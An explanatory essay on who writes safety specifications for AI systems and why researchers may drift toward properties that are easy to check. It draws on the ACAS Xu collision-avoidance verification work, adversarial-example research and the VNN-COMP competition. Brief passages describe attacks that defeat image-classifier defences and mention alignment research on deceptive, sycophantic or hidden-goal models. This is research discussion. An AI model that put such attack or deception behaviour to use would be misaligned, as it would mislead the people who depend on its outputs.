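# What happens when researchers choose their own safety specifications

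## What a safety specification is and who chooses it

A safety specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough for someone to check the system against it. Engineers write specifications for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and researchers now write them for neural networks and other AI systems. A specification is made up of one or more properties, each a single condition that either holds or fails, such as "no two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other" or "the program answers within one second".

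Verification means showing, by proof or test, that a system meets its specification. Validation means showing that the specification captures what people need. A proof covers only the specification its author started from, so even a flawless proof doesn't rule out a dangerous omission in the specification. In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. A residual hazard is one that remains when every property in the specification holds.

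In January 2025 an American Eagle regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review of the technology, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) write that the collision avoidance system "performed as intended" in that accident. They see a need for a new version that extends to helicopters, which suggests that what the system was intended to do was too narrow.

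The person or company that builds or studies a system often writes its safety specification too, which is called self-specification. The worry is that people who choose their own test may shift toward properties that are easy to check, more than the relevance of those properties to serious hazards justifies. This shift is called drift. A reasonable reply is that a young field has to start with what it can check, and that work on easy properties makes harder ones feasible. The oldest benchmark in neural network verification, a collision adviser for drones, gives some support to both views.

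### One property, in words and in numbers

Most tools for verifying neural networks accept properties of a single shape, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, set out formally. Write f for the network, P for a condition on its input (the precondition) and Q for a condition on its output (the postcondition). The property is then:

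For every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input that P covers, including untested ones. The proof establishes nothing about inputs outside P. Local robustness, the usual choice in this field, has the same form. It requires that the network's answer not change when a given input changes by less than a set amount.

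The collision adviser, ACAS Xu, tracks another aircraft (the intruder) and issues one of five advisories to its own aircraft: a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict" (no turn necessary). Its designers stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is worryingly large for certified aircraft hardware, and researchers proposed replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that fit in three megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It takes a distance, two angles and two speeds as input and scores each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

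*Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced a verification algorithm of the same name, lists ten properties for these networks. Under property 3, if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise clear of conflict. The formal precondition is a good deal more specific:

- The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away.
- Its bearing is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead.
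- Its heading differs from the drone's by at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite.
- The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The Reluplex team proved this for all 42 networks they tried, in just under eight hours of computing. They left out three networks, which cover encounters where the last advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least another minute.

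Two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second from 1,800 feet apart meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the drone sideways by roughly 20 feet, so if the two share an altitude, an aircraft that first turns at this point has turned too late. The formula covers only a 300-foot band of distances in an operating range of 60,760 feet, although the English sentence seems to cover an intruder several miles away. The property is still worth having, because a network that failed it would be badly flawed. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes properties of this kind as "only sanity checks", which seems about right.

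Property 2 requires that when the intruder is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" advisory never gets the worst score. The Reluplex team found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. They report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. That may well be the correct engineering judgement, but it means the freedom to choose a property can extend to deciding, after seeing the result, whether a failure counts.

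### From one advisory to a whole flight

Passengers and pilots need a claim about entire encounters. A modest step towards this is to keep the precondition-and-postcondition form but take the precondition from physics. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) did this in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*. They worked out the regions in which each advisory is safe to give, then checked whether a network modelled on collision avoidance systems ever gave an advisory outside its region, and found thousands of cases where it did.

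A claim about a whole flight also needs a world model, a description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings, to account for what happens between one advisory and the next. Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source networks as stand-ins for the ACAS X family, one that advises climbing or descending and one that advises turning. For each, they divided the space of possible encounters into small cells (653,600 in the vertical case) and used a verifier to find every advisory the network could give within each cell. They then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could occupy one second later. They repeated this until the set of reachable cells either stopped changing or included a near mid-air collision.

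The vertical system passed when Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that the pilot's acceleration stays within a band around a nominal value for each advisory. The proof still held when they widened the band by 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. When the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond, a near collision was possible until the researchers added a rule against reversing the advisory twice. For the turning system, the proof failed with position errors of up to 5 percent. The method overestimates where aircraft can go, so a failed proof shows that the guarantee no longer holds, but not that aircraft would collide.

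Another, less visible concession was that the proof assumed a gentler pilot than the design did. When Julian and Kochenderfer designed the vertical system, they allowed a pilot with no active advisory to accelerate at up to 10.7 feet per second squared, but the proof started from a limit of 3. They explain that a design method can give unlikely behaviour a low probability, whereas a proof has to hold for every behaviour its model permits, so the model must be narrower.

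Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, returned to the original prototype networks and tested them under assumptions about as generous as possible. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory immediately and exactly. Working backwards from near collisions, they usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which following the networks' advisories leads to one. In one such encounter, a fast intruder approaches from behind, and the drone is already moving out of its path when the network turns it back in. Bak and Tran proved that a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid is safe for drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and they found a near collision in the unrounded system as well.

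Real pilots do not always follow advisories. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with the advisory from their collision avoidance system. Researchers can account for this by assigning a probability to disobedience. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) assumes that the aircraft accelerates against its advisory 20 percent of the time, and the resulting guarantees depend on that assumption.

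Even then, the claim is about near mid-air collisions, which are a measurable proxy for actual collisions. Katz and colleagues define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The proxy is convenient because a simulator can treat each aircraft as a point, and it is cautious because fewer than one in ten such events would be an actual collision. Designers commonly report a risk ratio, which compares the probability of a near collision with and without the system. Bak and Tran object that a system can do well on this average and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in their tail-chase case.

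The history of this benchmark fits the reply about young fields fairly well. The sanity checks came in 2017, followed by whole encounters with simplified systems in 2019 and the prototype's full range of speeds in 2022. Katz and colleagues credit the early work on these networks with helping to start the field of neural network verification. But five years after *Reluplex*, Bak and Tran observed that most research still dealt with properties of a single answer.

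### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches that make three parts explicit for AI systems in general. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

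In Julian and Kochenderfer's study, the world model is the equations of motion plus the assumed pilot, the specification is that no near collision is reachable, and the verifier is the cell-by-cell search. Property 3 has no world model, so it can constrain only what the network outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues note more generally that one can verify relations between inputs and outputs without a world model, but people often want guarantees about outcomes.

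How reliably a guarantee "relative to the world model" holds in reality depends on how accurate the model is. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 percent.

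An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out dangerous, complicated plans would show that accurate models are possible. The first answer is sound, though explicit assumptions can still be false. The second is not enough, because people cannot audit a model inside an opaque AI, and the paper's own scale for world models puts a black-box simulator at level 1 out of 5.

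They also rank specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7 (everything people might want, in every context). Level 3 covers hand-written specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally, and property 3 would belong here. Level 6 covers hand-written specifications for comprehensive properties, which take substantial effort to express. If drift occurs, we would expect to see many researchers using level 3 specifications for problems that need level 6.

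Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the specification to encode "societal risk criteria, which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". Such criteria can include a limit on how many accidents of a given size society will accept per year. The word "ideally" makes deliberation a recommendation, so a developer could draft the criteria alone. But Dalrymple and colleagues expect an explicit specification to help outsiders, since a regulator can dispute a written assumption more easily than an unwritten one.

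### Who chooses, and what they get to decide

Cordeiro and colleagues report that the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software also wrote the properties in the ACAS Xu benchmark. This is a clear case of self-specification. For equipment carried on airliners, committees at two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, instead agree on the required performance by consensus. Katz and colleagues list the participants as regulators, manufacturers, unions of pilots and air traffic controllers, system designers and aircraft operators. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, then issues its own order, which can add to or delete from the committees' standard.

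The committees' wider membership affects what the specification contains, though passengers are not listed as participants. Pilots who receive too many needless alerts stop trusting the system, so the committees look at how often it alerts as well as how often it fails. The developers of ACAS X spent 15 months tuning its logic against measures of both.

Whoever writes a specification makes at least four decisions. The table lists choices from the ACAS Xu research alongside alternatives considered in other work on collision avoidance.

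| Decision | A choice in the ACAS Xu research | A different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazard | Collision with one intruder | Several intruders at once, or alerts so frequent that pilots ignore them |
| Which property | The advisory for a single set of inputs | Separation throughout the encounter |
| Which threshold | 500 feet of horizontal separation | A shorter distance for small drones |
| Which simplified system | Perfect sensors, instant obedience, an intruder flying straight | Sensor error, slow pilots, an intruder that turns |

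A researcher writing a paper can make all four decisions alone, and so can a developer unconstrained by customers or regulators. A customer can write the hazard and the threshold into a contract and leave the property and the simplifications to the supplier. A funder influences the choice of hazard by deciding which projects to pay for. The roles can also overlap. The FAA, which approves collision avoidance equipment, also funded the development of all four variants of ACAS X through the manager of its collision avoidance program.

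A regulator can set the threshold and decide how manufacturers must demonstrate compliance, although in aviation it starts from a standard that manufacturers helped to write. Members of the affected public, if consulted, can say which harms matter to them and how often is too often, but they are poorly placed to say what pilot reaction time the proof should assume. Specialists chose both the five-second delay assumed by the system now in airliners and the zero delay assumed by Bak and Tran.

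## Why free choice may favour properties that are easy to check

A researcher who chooses the hazard, the property, the threshold and the simplified system has also chosen, to a large extent, how likely the project is to work. The case for expecting drift starts from that fact. It doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith, only four ordinary habits of research:

1. Researchers pick topics partly by their chance of success.
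2. They simplify the system until they can check the property they picked.
3. They publish the attempts that worked and shelve the rest.
4. Other researchers reuse the resulting tools and tests, which raises the chance of success for the next project of the same kind.

There is some evidence for each step, though nearly all of it comes from sciences other than AI safety.

### From one choice to a crowded field

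Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from their own papers. Across 25,139 sets of ratings, the scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more than twice as strongly on its probability of being true (coefficient 0.31) as on its feasibility (0.13) or novelty (0.12). Bao and colleagues read this as risk aversion. But they left out computing, and they measured what scientists said they would pursue, which may differ from what they actually pursue.

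*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) reports that scientists avoid most opportunities for high-risk work, but take more risk than they would if they cared only about citations. Winners of prizes in biomedicine and chemistry use rare, risky strategies more often than their colleagues.

Scientists largely set their own rewards, so it's odd that those rewards would discourage ambition. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, explain this with a model in which the scientific community sees results but not effort or risk. When a project produces nothing, the community can't tell whether the project was risky or the scientist was lazy. To encourage hard work, it has to reward publications above failures, which penalises risky projects. It could compensate by rewarding major discoveries very generously, but scientists would then face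 more risk to their livelihoods than they want.

In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, a project with risk r and effort e (both between 0 and 1) yields e × r × (1 − r) units of science on average. Output peaks at 0.25, when e is 1 and r is 0.5. The reward scheme that scientists prefer leaves them better off but yields about 0.203, roughly a fifth less. The model assumes that scientists are identical and each do one project. Gross and Bergstrom proved the bias towards caution only for the case where effort affects nothing but the chance of publication.

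Researchers took the second step, simplification, with the collision adviser when they assumed perfect sensors and instant obedience. AI tools may add to the pressure to simplify. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that these tools need a numerical signal to optimise, which favours problems that people can quantify. It cites an analysis of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63 percent. This contraction is fairly small and concerns science in general.

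Another possible reason is the "file drawer" problem, in which scientists leave failed investigations unpublished. For safety properties, the missing paper might describe a year of failing to prove that a drone can avoid two intruders at once. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the property is intractable or nobody has tried to prove it.

Reuse could turn individual choices into a trend. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes how researchers' choices become more conservative as they adopt a field's standard questions, methods, data and norms of evaluation. In simulations for *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), scientists who copied whatever looked successful crowded together and ended up with worse theories. Such copying is most likely to do harm where progress depends on the best solutions; it does less harm, and may even help, where the aim is to avoid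 failures. Inventing a verification method looks like the first kind of problem and keeping a deployed system safe looks more like the second, so it isn't clear how far the result applies here.

Leaving a crowded topic is also expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health and found that moving scientists to marginally different topics takes substantial funding. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), said a small change of direction would cost an extra $1 million per year, a four-fold increase in funds. Verification researchers can probably move for less because they have no wet laboratory to refit.

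Research may shift towards safer projects even without conscious calculation. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates communities in which successful research strategies spread. In the simulations, labs that attempt risky projects become rarer if those projects rarely win credit. Risk-taking prevails more often when successful risky work brings larger rewards.

### Multitask incentives

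In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed the economic theory of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. They discuss teachers, who can spend time on basic skills, which standardised exams measure, or on curiosity and creative thinking, which the exams miss. Paying teachers by exam results may make them work harder, but it also changes how they divide their time.

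In the model, the worker earns fixed pay plus a set bonus for each unit of measured performance. Suppose that how tired the worker gets depends only on the total hours spent on the two tasks. Any bonus then leads the worker to put every hour into the measurable task. If the employer gets nothing of value without the unmeasurable task, the best contract pays only a fixed wage. This requires people to be willing to do some work without a bonus, which seems a safe assumption about researchers.

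Holmstrom and Milgrom also cover tasks that help or hinder each other. Let B₁ and B₂ be the marginal benefits of the measurable and unmeasurable tasks. Let C₁₂ be the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and let C₂₂ be the rate at which the unmeasurable task's own marginal cost rises. If the worker does some of both, the best α has the same sign as:

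B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

If the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should reward the measurable task less, or even penalise it. If practice at one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward the measurable task more. Much of the disagreement about easy safety properties is about the sign of C₁₂. Critics think work on easy properties takes time that hard ones need, while defenders think it makes work on the hard ones easier.

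The analogy with research is imperfect because no single employer sets α for a scientist, although Gross and Bergstrom partly address this by treating the whole community as the employer. A more important difference is that researchers who choose their own specifications also choose the test their work is judged by, unlike the teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, who doesn't write the exam. The pull towards measurable work should therefore be stronger than in their model.

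They also suggest splitting the job as a remedy. One person has strong incentives to do the tasks that are easy to measure, and another does the rest for a steady wage. In safety research, that would mean long, secure funding for people who work on properties that nobody can yet score. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) applies the theory to AI research and peer review, and warns that automation lets researchers adapt more quickly to whatever reviewers reward.

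### Goodhart's law

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory is about where people put their effort, while Goodhart's law is about how useful a measure remains once people try to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern in past data tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". The pattern can be real beforehand but, as Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, it may depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

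Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a proxy and a goal can come apart:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. If goal and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, half of a top scorer's lead is noise on average.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range, but people push it to values where the relationship no longer holds.
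- Causal: someone changes the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal, as when a teacher alters the grades.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the fact that others rely on the proxy.

These problems concern how the property relates to the hazard, so a formal proof that a system has the property does not help with them. For example, among networks that nobody trained for local robustness, the more robust ones might well be better at recognising objects in general, but once engineers train for it directly, a high score may show only that the training worked.

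### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A researcher can spend one period on property A, which is easy to check, or on property B, which is hard to check. Both take the same resources to attempt.

| | Property A | Property B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harm removed by a success | 1 unit | 10 units |
| Expected successes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
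| Expected harm removed | 0.8 units | 2.0 units |

A researcher who earns the same credit for any success picks A, while a funder who counts harm picks B. The researcher would switch to B only if a success on B earned more than four times the credit of a success on A, because A is four times as likely to succeed (0.8 versus 0.2).

Four times is probably an underestimate, because researchers dislike risking their careers. If the value a researcher places on credit grows with its square root, a common way to represent risk aversion, a success on B has to earn more than 16 times the credit of a success on A. Credit for honest failures lowers the required multiple. If a failed attempt at either property earns half the credit of a success on A, the multiple falls from 4 to 2.5 for a researcher who is indifferent to risk. Registered Reports, in which a journal accepts a study on its design before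 the results are in, offer something close to this credit for failures. Gross and Bergstrom caution that they may also discourage studies whose premises other scientists doubt.

Choosing A is not always drift, because if B's chance of success is below 0.08, A removes more expected harm and the funder should want it too. The researcher and the funder disagree only when B's chance is between 0.08 and 0.8. The funder's preference also depends on the estimate that B would remove 10 units of harm, which in practice somebody has to guess. If B removes fewer than 4 units, A is the better choice.

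The example also shows why counting papers can mislead readers about how a field divides its effort. Suppose 50 researchers work on A and 50 on B, and each publishes only if successful. They will publish about 40 papers on A and 10 on B, so 80 percent of the papers will be about the easy property even though the field divided its effort equally.

The main argument for starting with A is that work on A may teach researchers something that helps with B, which the example has so far left out. Suppose researchers make one attempt in each of two periods, and there are several hazards of each kind, so a second success removes as much harm as the first. Two attempts at B remove 4 units of harm on average. An attempt at A followed by one at B removes 0.8 + 10 × (0.2 + d), where d is the amount by which work on A raises B's chance of success. Starting with A is better only if d is more than 0.12.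 If a first attempt at B would also raise the second attempt's chance of success, d has to be more than 0.12 plus that increase.

Starting with easy work is much easier to justify over a longer period, provided that people eventually move on from it. With ten periods, spending one on A is worthwhile if it raises B's chance by about 0.013 in each of the nine that follow. Spending five on A is worthwhile if they raise it by 0.12 in total. Spending nine on A can't be worthwhile, however much people learn, because only one attempt at B remains.

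A researcher who earns credit per success will move from A to B after the first period only if B's chance of success has risen from 0.2 to at least 0.8, so d must be at least 0.6. In the two-period case, when d is between 0.12 and 0.6, doing A and then B would reduce harm the most, but the researcher does A twice.

### What happened to a toy game

Research on adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err, offers an approximate test of the learning argument. Much of this research uses the same simple game. The attacker may change an image by less than a set amount, and the defender wins if the classifier still labels it correctly. The defender's goal is therefore close to local robustness.

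Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a practical reason for the game. To score a classifier on arbitrary images, researchers would need people to label every image, which is slow and expensive. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so a program can reuse the original label to score the classifier. For this purpose, the permitted change should be as large as possible without altering what the picture shows, even if a person would notice it.

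Goodfellow called the game "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. The comparison is a good argument for studying the game, since a convenient test case can be useful without being the problem researchers ultimately want to solve. A simple, well-defined problem on which everyone's methods fail is a reasonable place to look for basic insight. Even failed defences were useful, because breaking them led researchers to develop stronger attacks. The work also produced a training method that did best in a benchmark for learning from partly labelled data.

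Goodfellow had hoped that some simple method would win the game and also do well on inputs that are hard to score. He reported that the best defences instead came from optimising the game's score directly, and that they did not carry over to changes outside the permitted set. Defences with formal proofs also failed to carry over, because each proof covered only one way of measuring the size of a change. In the terms of the worked example, several years of work on A had raised B's chance very little.

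A month later, Goodfellow co-authored a much harsher assessment, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). He and his colleagues found that well over fifty papers used essentially these rules, many of them citing security as the reason. They then looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would have to make changes that no human could notice, and did not find a compelling one.

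The usual example of an attack was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing try to evade automated detection by cropping or re-filming the video, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch. None of these attackers has to start from a given input and stay close to it.

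Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defence for images of handwritten digits, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break within the rules. When Gilmer's team altered background pixels freely but left the digit legible, the defence failed every time. A cruder attack that drew a random line across the image succeeded after a median of six tries and required no knowledge of the network.

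This is strong evidence that winning the game had not made classifiers secure. Gilmer and colleagues' failure to find a realistic scenario is weaker evidence, because they searched in 2018 and allowed that one might still emerge. Their criticism is aimed at papers that claim a security benefit. Most of it would not apply to a paper that presented small-perturbation research as basic science that may later help security, which is how Goodfellow defends it in a footnote. Gilmer and colleagues observe that quantifiable rules make follow-up research easier, and they take the large number of papers both as evidence of this and as a reason to be careful about where the rules apply.

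The game was not easy to win, but its rules made it easy to appear to win, and that was enough for a paper. Labelling took little effort, but computing a network's true score is intractable in general, so most researchers estimated it by running a particular attack. If the attack was weak, the defence looked strong. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work showed to be less robust than originally reported.

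In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same decade. They argue that researchers pursued target metrics without rigorous, standardised evaluation, and so produced ad hoc defences that others soon broke. They worry that research on large language models will repeat this pattern, and want it to focus on simpler sub-problems where progress is measurable.

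The worked example can also illustrate their argument. Suppose nobody can reliably tell whether an attempt at B has succeeded, so some claimed successes are false and remove no harm. If more than 60 percent are false, B removes less harm than A. A property that is easy to check then has a considerable advantage, because researchers find out when they are wrong.

Schwinn also led the later *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which concludes that language models used as judges do not reliably measure adversarial robustness. That supports the complaint about measurement, but also suggests that an easily produced score can mean little. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) offers a shared toolbox for robustness research on language models, a step towards the reproducibility that Schwinn and colleagues asked for. They also promised a retrospective after a year or more. Unfortunately, none seems to have appeared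 by December 2026; it could have shown whether simpler objectives led to progress.

Gilmer and colleagues object that the property had no clear connection to a hazard, while Schwinn and colleagues object that researchers measured it badly. These criticisms can both be true, because measuring a property better doesn't make it relevant to a hazard.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, are having a similar argument. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog (August 2026) describes using AI agents to mitigate failures such as deception and sycophancy, a task chosen partly because proxies can measure success. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike proposes that researchers write a rubric for less measurable areas, optimise against it and keep refining it until it is hard to game. This is a sensible answer to Goodhart's law, but it relies on somebody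 noticing when the rubric no longer matches the goal. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes the field's counterpart to fruit flies, "model organisms" research, which studies misalignment in toy environments where success and failure are measurable.

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) argues for measurable progress in auditing, the search for hidden problems in a model's behaviour or goals. Richard Ngo replied that great science comes from new concepts, which researchers can't compare numerically with the old ones. If Ngo is right, the most valuable work may be on properties that nobody has formulated yet, and that work has no success rate to report.

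### Three explanations for the same pattern

If most of a field's published properties turn out to be easy to check, incentives could be the reason. Researchers may also have tried hard properties and failed, or they may be deliberately using easy properties as stepping stones. These explanations lead to different expectations, but they can all be partly true. Difficulty is also one of the reasons incentives matter, since credit per success wouldn't favour easy properties if hard ones were just as likely to work.

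| Observation | Incentives | Sheer difficulty | Stepping stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funder pays much more for hard properties | People switch, and a fair number succeed | People switch, and nearly all fail | People succeed mainly where earlier tools apply |
| Someone collects unpublished attempts at hard properties | Few attempts | Many failed attempts | Few attempts so far, but plans to make them |
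| Researchers solve an easy property | They move to variants of it | They try harder properties and get stuck | They use the same tools on harder properties |
| Researchers gain secure jobs | They choose harder properties | Their choices change little | Their choices change little |

Changing the rewards is the most informative of these tests, because it can show whether researchers are unwilling to work on the hard properties or unable to. The funder would have to pay enough and wait long enough. Myers's results suggest that a modest grant might persuade very few researchers to change what they work on, and that failure wouldn't show that the hard properties were impossible.

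A collection of failed attempts would be cheaper and would correct for the bias that arises when failures go unpublished, although people may be reluctant to contribute. The comparison by job security is the least reliable of the four. Prize winners do take more risks, but perhaps they won their prizes because they were already inclined to take them.

The evidence on what researchers do after a success is mixed. Work on the collision adviser moved from single answers to whole encounters within two years, as one would expect if easy properties were stepping stones to harder ones. In research on adversarial examples, more than fifty papers kept to nearly the same rules, which fits better with explanations based on incentives and the reuse of tools. The properties that researchers submit to verification competitions could provide more evidence.

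The stepping-stone explanation is also the easiest of the three to give after the fact, since almost any easy result might one day help with a harder one. Researchers who mean it could say in advance which harder property they are aiming at, what they expect to carry over to it and when they will check. Goodfellow's work on a toy game met part of this standard. He and his colleagues had hoped that solutions would generalise beyond the game, and he later reported that the solutions had not.

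## What researchers ask neural network verifiers to prove

The property that researchers most often ask neural network verifiers to prove is local robustness. Let f be a network that assigns a class to an input x, such as an image, and let ε be the largest permitted change. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write the property like this:

For every input x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

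The double bars stand for a distance, which researchers often measure as the largest change to any single number in the input. For an image, each number is one colour value in one pixel. A typical ε is 1/255 of the full range, or one step on the usual 256-level scale, which few people would notice. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 of these values. If each can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same, there are more than 10^1,400 altered images. That is too many to test, which is why a proof is useful.

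### No world model and no expert

Whoever wrote property 3 for the collision adviser had to know which distances, headings and speeds make an encounter dangerous. A researcher writing a local robustness property needs only a trained network, a correctly labelled example and a value for ε. Like property 3, a local robustness property needs no world model. A short script can turn a folder of test images into thousands of these properties.

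Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, says robustness is the most-studied property because it is generic and neural networks are notoriously fragile. Program verification usually aims to prove that a program computes the right function, but this isn't possible for most networks because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. Alberti and colleagues make the same point about images and text in general. For these inputs, local robustness may be one of the few properties that anyone can write down.

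Local robustness is easy to state but hard to prove. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) recall in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the Reluplex team showed the problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of unit. In practice, a verifier that always gives a definite answer may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. A researcher who chooses local robustness therefore avoids the work of specification but takes on a great deal of computation. Any drift in this field is towards properties that are easy to state and score, however hard they are to prove.

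The definition does not tie ε to a hazard, and each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one example. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should ideally cover every input the network will receive in use, but that set usually has no precise definition. People approximate it with small regions around the examples they already have. A self-driving car's camera will almost never produce an image inside one of those regions.

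### How the competition chooses its problems

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, is the best public record of what researchers choose to verify. Teams submit verifiers, and the organisers run them all on the same problems. Participants help choose those problems, so the competition is an example of researchers choosing their own specifications.

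Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, write that dozens of papers on neural network verification appeared each year, many of them proposing both a new method and new benchmarks to test it on. Researchers could put more effort into tuning their method to the benchmarks they had picked, which made comparisons unfair. A shared set of benchmarks partly remedies this, although teams may still tune their tools for each one.

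*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's rules. An instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Tool teams and outsiders proposed benchmarks between April and June, and the tool teams then voted on them. Benchmarks backed by at least half of the teams entered the regular track, and those backed by fewer teams, but at least one, entered the extended track. Every proposal got at least one vote, and the voting placed 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in the extended track.

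A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. A benchmark about a power grid therefore counts as much as one about small photographs. The published ranking is based on the regular track.

The table lists all 25 benchmarks. The last column shows how many of the seven tools appear in the results for each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team, led from the University of Illinois, won the competition.

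| Benchmark | Proposer | What the verifier must prove | Track | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys | α,β-CROWN team with Northeastern University | Prediction errors stay within bounds; larger inputs give larger outputs | Regular | 6 |
| CIFAR100 | α,β-CROWN team | Local robustness (images) | Regular | 5 |
| TinyImageNet | α,β-CROWN team | Local robustness (images) | Regular | 5 |
| SoundnessBench | α,β-CROWN team | Artificial properties with hidden counterexamples | Regular | 3 |
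| ViT | α,β-CROWN team | Local robustness (images) | Extended | 3 |
| YOLO | α,β-CROWN team | A detector still finds an object after small image changes | Extended | 4 |
| LSNC-ReLU | α,β-CROWN team | A drone controller is stable | Extended | 1 |
| cGAN | Stony Brook (nnenum team) | A generated image shows a vehicle at the requested distance | Regular | 6 |
| LinearizeNN | Stony Brook (nnenum team) | An aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a linear model | Regular | 7 |
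| VGGNet16 | Stony Brook (nnenum team) | Local robustness (images) | Extended | 4 |
| Relusplitter | George Mason (NeuralSAT team) | Properties from older benchmarks, on networks altered to be harder | Extended | 5 |
| CORA | CORA team, Munich | Local robustness (images) | Regular | 6 |
| Distribution shift | Marabou team | Robustness to slanted digits | Regular | 5 |
| Collins RUL CNN | Collins Aerospace | Robustness, monotonicity and expected ranges for a component's remaining life | Regular | 7 |
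| ml4acopf | Georgia Tech and Los Alamos | Power grid limits hold within a tolerance | Extended | 4 |
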